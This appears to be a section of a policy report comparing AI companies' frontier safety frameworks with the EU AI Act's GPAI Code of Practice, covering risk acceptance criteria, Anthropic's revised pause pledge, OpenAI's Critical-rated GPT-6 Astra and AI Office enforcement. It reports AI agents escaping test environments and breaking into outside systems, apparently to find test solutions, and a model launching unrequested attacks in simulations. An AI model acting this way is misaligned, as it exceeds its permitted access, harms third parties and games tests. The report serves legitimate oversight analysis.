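xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has what the five policies in the table lack, a numerical rule that it calls a risk acceptance criterion. xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in 20 "restricted" queries. The company developed the underlying set of questions for biology and chemistry, so the figure does not cover cyber offence. A second rule concerns loss of control. The model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

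The first figure is a control indicator in the terms of SaferAI's framework, because it measures a safeguard, namely how often the model refuses, and does not measure what the model could do if it complied. Two models that each answer 4 percent of dangerous questions can pose different risks, since a weak model's answers may be useless while a very capable model's may include the one answer that a group was missing.

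Users can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.96^20) of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse every version of a question or answer all of them once someone finds the right trick. A rate averaged over many questions cannot distinguish these cases.

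The rate also depends on which questions the testers ask. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 restricted queries, which is twice the 5 percent limit. If the testers add 150 crude requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 10 out of 250, or 4 percent, and the model passes even though it is as dangerous as before.

Even so, the rule has an advantage over a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Anyone with the questions and access to the model could check it, and xAI could not quietly reinterpret it just before a release. It would be much more informative if combined with capability tiers, for example if xAI allowed a rate of one in 20 for a model that provides only textbook knowledge and one in 10,000 for a model that can correct an expert's mistakes. The final code requires capability-based tiers for the specified risks, so a response rate alone would not be enough for those risks.

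### How the policies compare with the code and with risk management

Researchers have compared these policies with two standards, and their conclusions at first seem to conflict. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies to the measures in the code's third draft. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

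*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study based on SaferAI's framework, gave no company more than 35 percent and the lowest 8 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The most common gaps included the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance and of capability thresholds at which a company would pause development.

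The two results are compatible. Stelling and colleagues looked for evidence that companies already did or promised something like what the draft required, and a single sentence about thresholds could count. The scoring study measured how closely the policies resembled risk management in established industries. The companies had therefore written about most of the code's subjects but left out the element that would turn their tiers into a limit on harm.

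CSET similarly found, from assessments available in July 2025, that companies had left acceptable risk "almost universally undefined". It also cited a report in which fewer than half of the firms described substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Even a well-written tier for an ability has no effect if the company does not test for that ability.

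All three assessments rely on public documents, so they may underrate a company with strict internal criteria and overrate one whose documents are better than its testing. They also predate most of the Frameworks written for the final code, which makes them better evidence of companies' early criteria than of those in the Frameworks the AI Office now holds.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, changed that commitment. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

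A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its competitors continue, dangerous models will still appear, and the careful company will have less influence over how the industry handles them. On this view, the relevant measure is a model's *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger it adds to a world that already contains its competitors' models.

Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition. It covers development as well as sale, so Anthropic would breach it by continuing to develop a model whose risks it had found unacceptable, even if a rival was close behind. Anthropic could instead write a criterion that counts a risk as acceptable if the model adds little to what competitors have already released. It would then comply with the letter of Measure 4.2, and the dispute would be over whether it had justified the criterion, as Measure 4.1 requires.

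Such a criterion is hard to justify as a general rule. Suppose the models on the market create a 3 percent chance of a disaster each year, and every company accepts a model that adds up to half a percentage point. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after six releases that each add the full half point, the chance is 6 percent, although every company has followed its rule. Koessler and colleagues foresaw this difficulty when they asked whether a baseline should include competitors' systems.

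OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a related clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

The AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A German account, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, adds that the Office had not yet presented a final method for deciding when a competitor's model is unsafe enough to justify one. The Office therefore seems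 willing to tolerate such clauses within limits, even though the code does not mention them. Those limits will depend on what counts as exceptional. AI companies compete constantly, so a clause that any rival's progress could trigger would hardly qualify.

Companies would have less need for these clauses if they could agree on common limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such coordination in September 2026. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts considers whether it would breach Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. He thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be lawful if they do not obstruct new entrants, but an agreement to limit output or protect established companies would be harder to defend.

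Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's public policy how the company would measure a "significant lead", or whether the Framework it gave the AI Office contains the same exception. Anthropic could have kept a stricter rule for the code. If it did, the change to the public policy is weaker evidence about its compliance in Europe than the headlines suggested.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

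OpenAI's framework, like the code, lets the company proceed at any level if it judges its safeguards sufficient, though the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. Reaching the highest published level therefore did not by itself require OpenAI to withhold the model, and the decision depended almost entirely on how well its safeguards worked.

The restrictions give a few testers the model's full abilities, which a dishonest tester or someone with a stolen account could misuse. Millions of other people may have access to a version that should refuse harmful requests, but a way around the refusals could spread quickly. If thieves copied the model itself, neither the access limits nor the refusals would protect against misuse. A margin under Measure 4.1 would need to cover all of these failures.

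The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous use, switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). The model completed an unrequested attack on a target outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

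These rates come from a simulation in which the Institute had removed the filters, so they do not give the probability that Astra will attack a real company or describe the product that OpenAI sells. They are still relevant to the margin because they indicate what could happen if the filters failed. A filter designed to stop criminals' requests may also miss an attack that the model starts on its own, so a safeguard that makes the risk of cyber offence acceptable might do much less to reduce the risk of loss of control.

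Because of Astra, OpenAI would also need to add a tier for cyber offence to the Framework it gives the AI Office. The final code requires at least one tier that the company's models have not reached, and the April 2025 framework has nothing above Critical. OpenAI would have to describe an ability beyond finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems without help, or divide the Critical level into several steps.

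Outsiders know that OpenAI placed the model in its top tier and released it with restrictions, but not how often the filters fail against skilled attackers, how much failure OpenAI allowed for, or what result would have led it to withhold the model. The AI Office can ask OpenAI for all of this information.

### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand corrective steps and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 91 allows the Office to request documents and other information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model with help from independent experts and access to the model and its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does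 the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It may also evaluate a model after its scientific advisers issue an alert about systemic risk.

These powers let the Office go beyond the Model Report. It can repeat a company's tests to find out whether the testers missed some of the model's abilities.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the safety questions as covering security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

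The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that, according to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, some developers were not sent the questions because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them. The reported subjects do not include acceptance criteria, but the answers could still affect those criteria, because a company that finds misuse after release may have to reconsider whether its original margin was wide enough.

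Accidents during testing then drew the Office's attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's solutions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic afterwards checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases where its models had entered other organisations' systems.

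On 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

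That remark implies a problem for the Model Reports, because a company cannot revise its conclusion about acceptable risk after an event it has not noticed.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The incidents also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers laboratory accidents. Huijts argues that it generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market, so such accidents may fall outside it. Hardwareluxx, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cites a Commission official who said the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

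The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, support a broad reading. They place the start of a model's lifecycle at the beginning of its large training run and require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on. This argument is good for models that a company later sells in the EU, but weaker for a model it never releases, because Article 55's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market.

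How much of Measure 4.2 the Office can enforce depends on whether the Act covers purely internal models. If it does not, a company that developed or used such a model with unacceptable risks would violate the code but could not be fined, because a fine requires a violation of the law. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction over the incidents.

### Guidance so far

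The AI Office has mostly preferred talking with companies to issuing formal orders. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for checking compliance, and has held them with providers since 2025. There, the Office could persuade a company to tighten a vague risk tier without anyone outside learning of it. That may produce better criteria sooner than a long legal dispute would, but it gives other companies no precedent to follow.

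SaferAI and other organisations wanted a more public approach and, before enforcement began, urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and that the Office should focus on the few developers of the most capable models.

The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is the main forum for interpreting the code. Its discussion of marginal-risk clauses is the most direct official guidance on acceptance criteria to date. The Commission has gone into more detail on who should make decisions within a company. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8, which requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. It combines legal analysis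 with best practice from other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist.

A similar report on Commitment 4 could be more consequential. It could use the same method to examine what aviation or chemical safety implies for a tier, a margin or an overall limit, and it would give companies an official text to compare their criteria against. The October report covers the organisation of risk management but not these questions.

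The Office is also working on the evidence behind the criteria. It has published a workshop report on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* and sought experts' views on "embedded" evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*. According to the Commission, it has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating agents. A new Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Better tests would put the Office in a stronger position to dispute a company's claim that its model is below a tier, but not the company's choice of where to set the tier.

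The European Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027. By then the AI Office should have several rounds of Frameworks and Model Reports from the same companies. It will be able to compare their cyber tiers, check whether a company changed a tier shortly before a release, and see how often companies relied on a marginal-risk clause.
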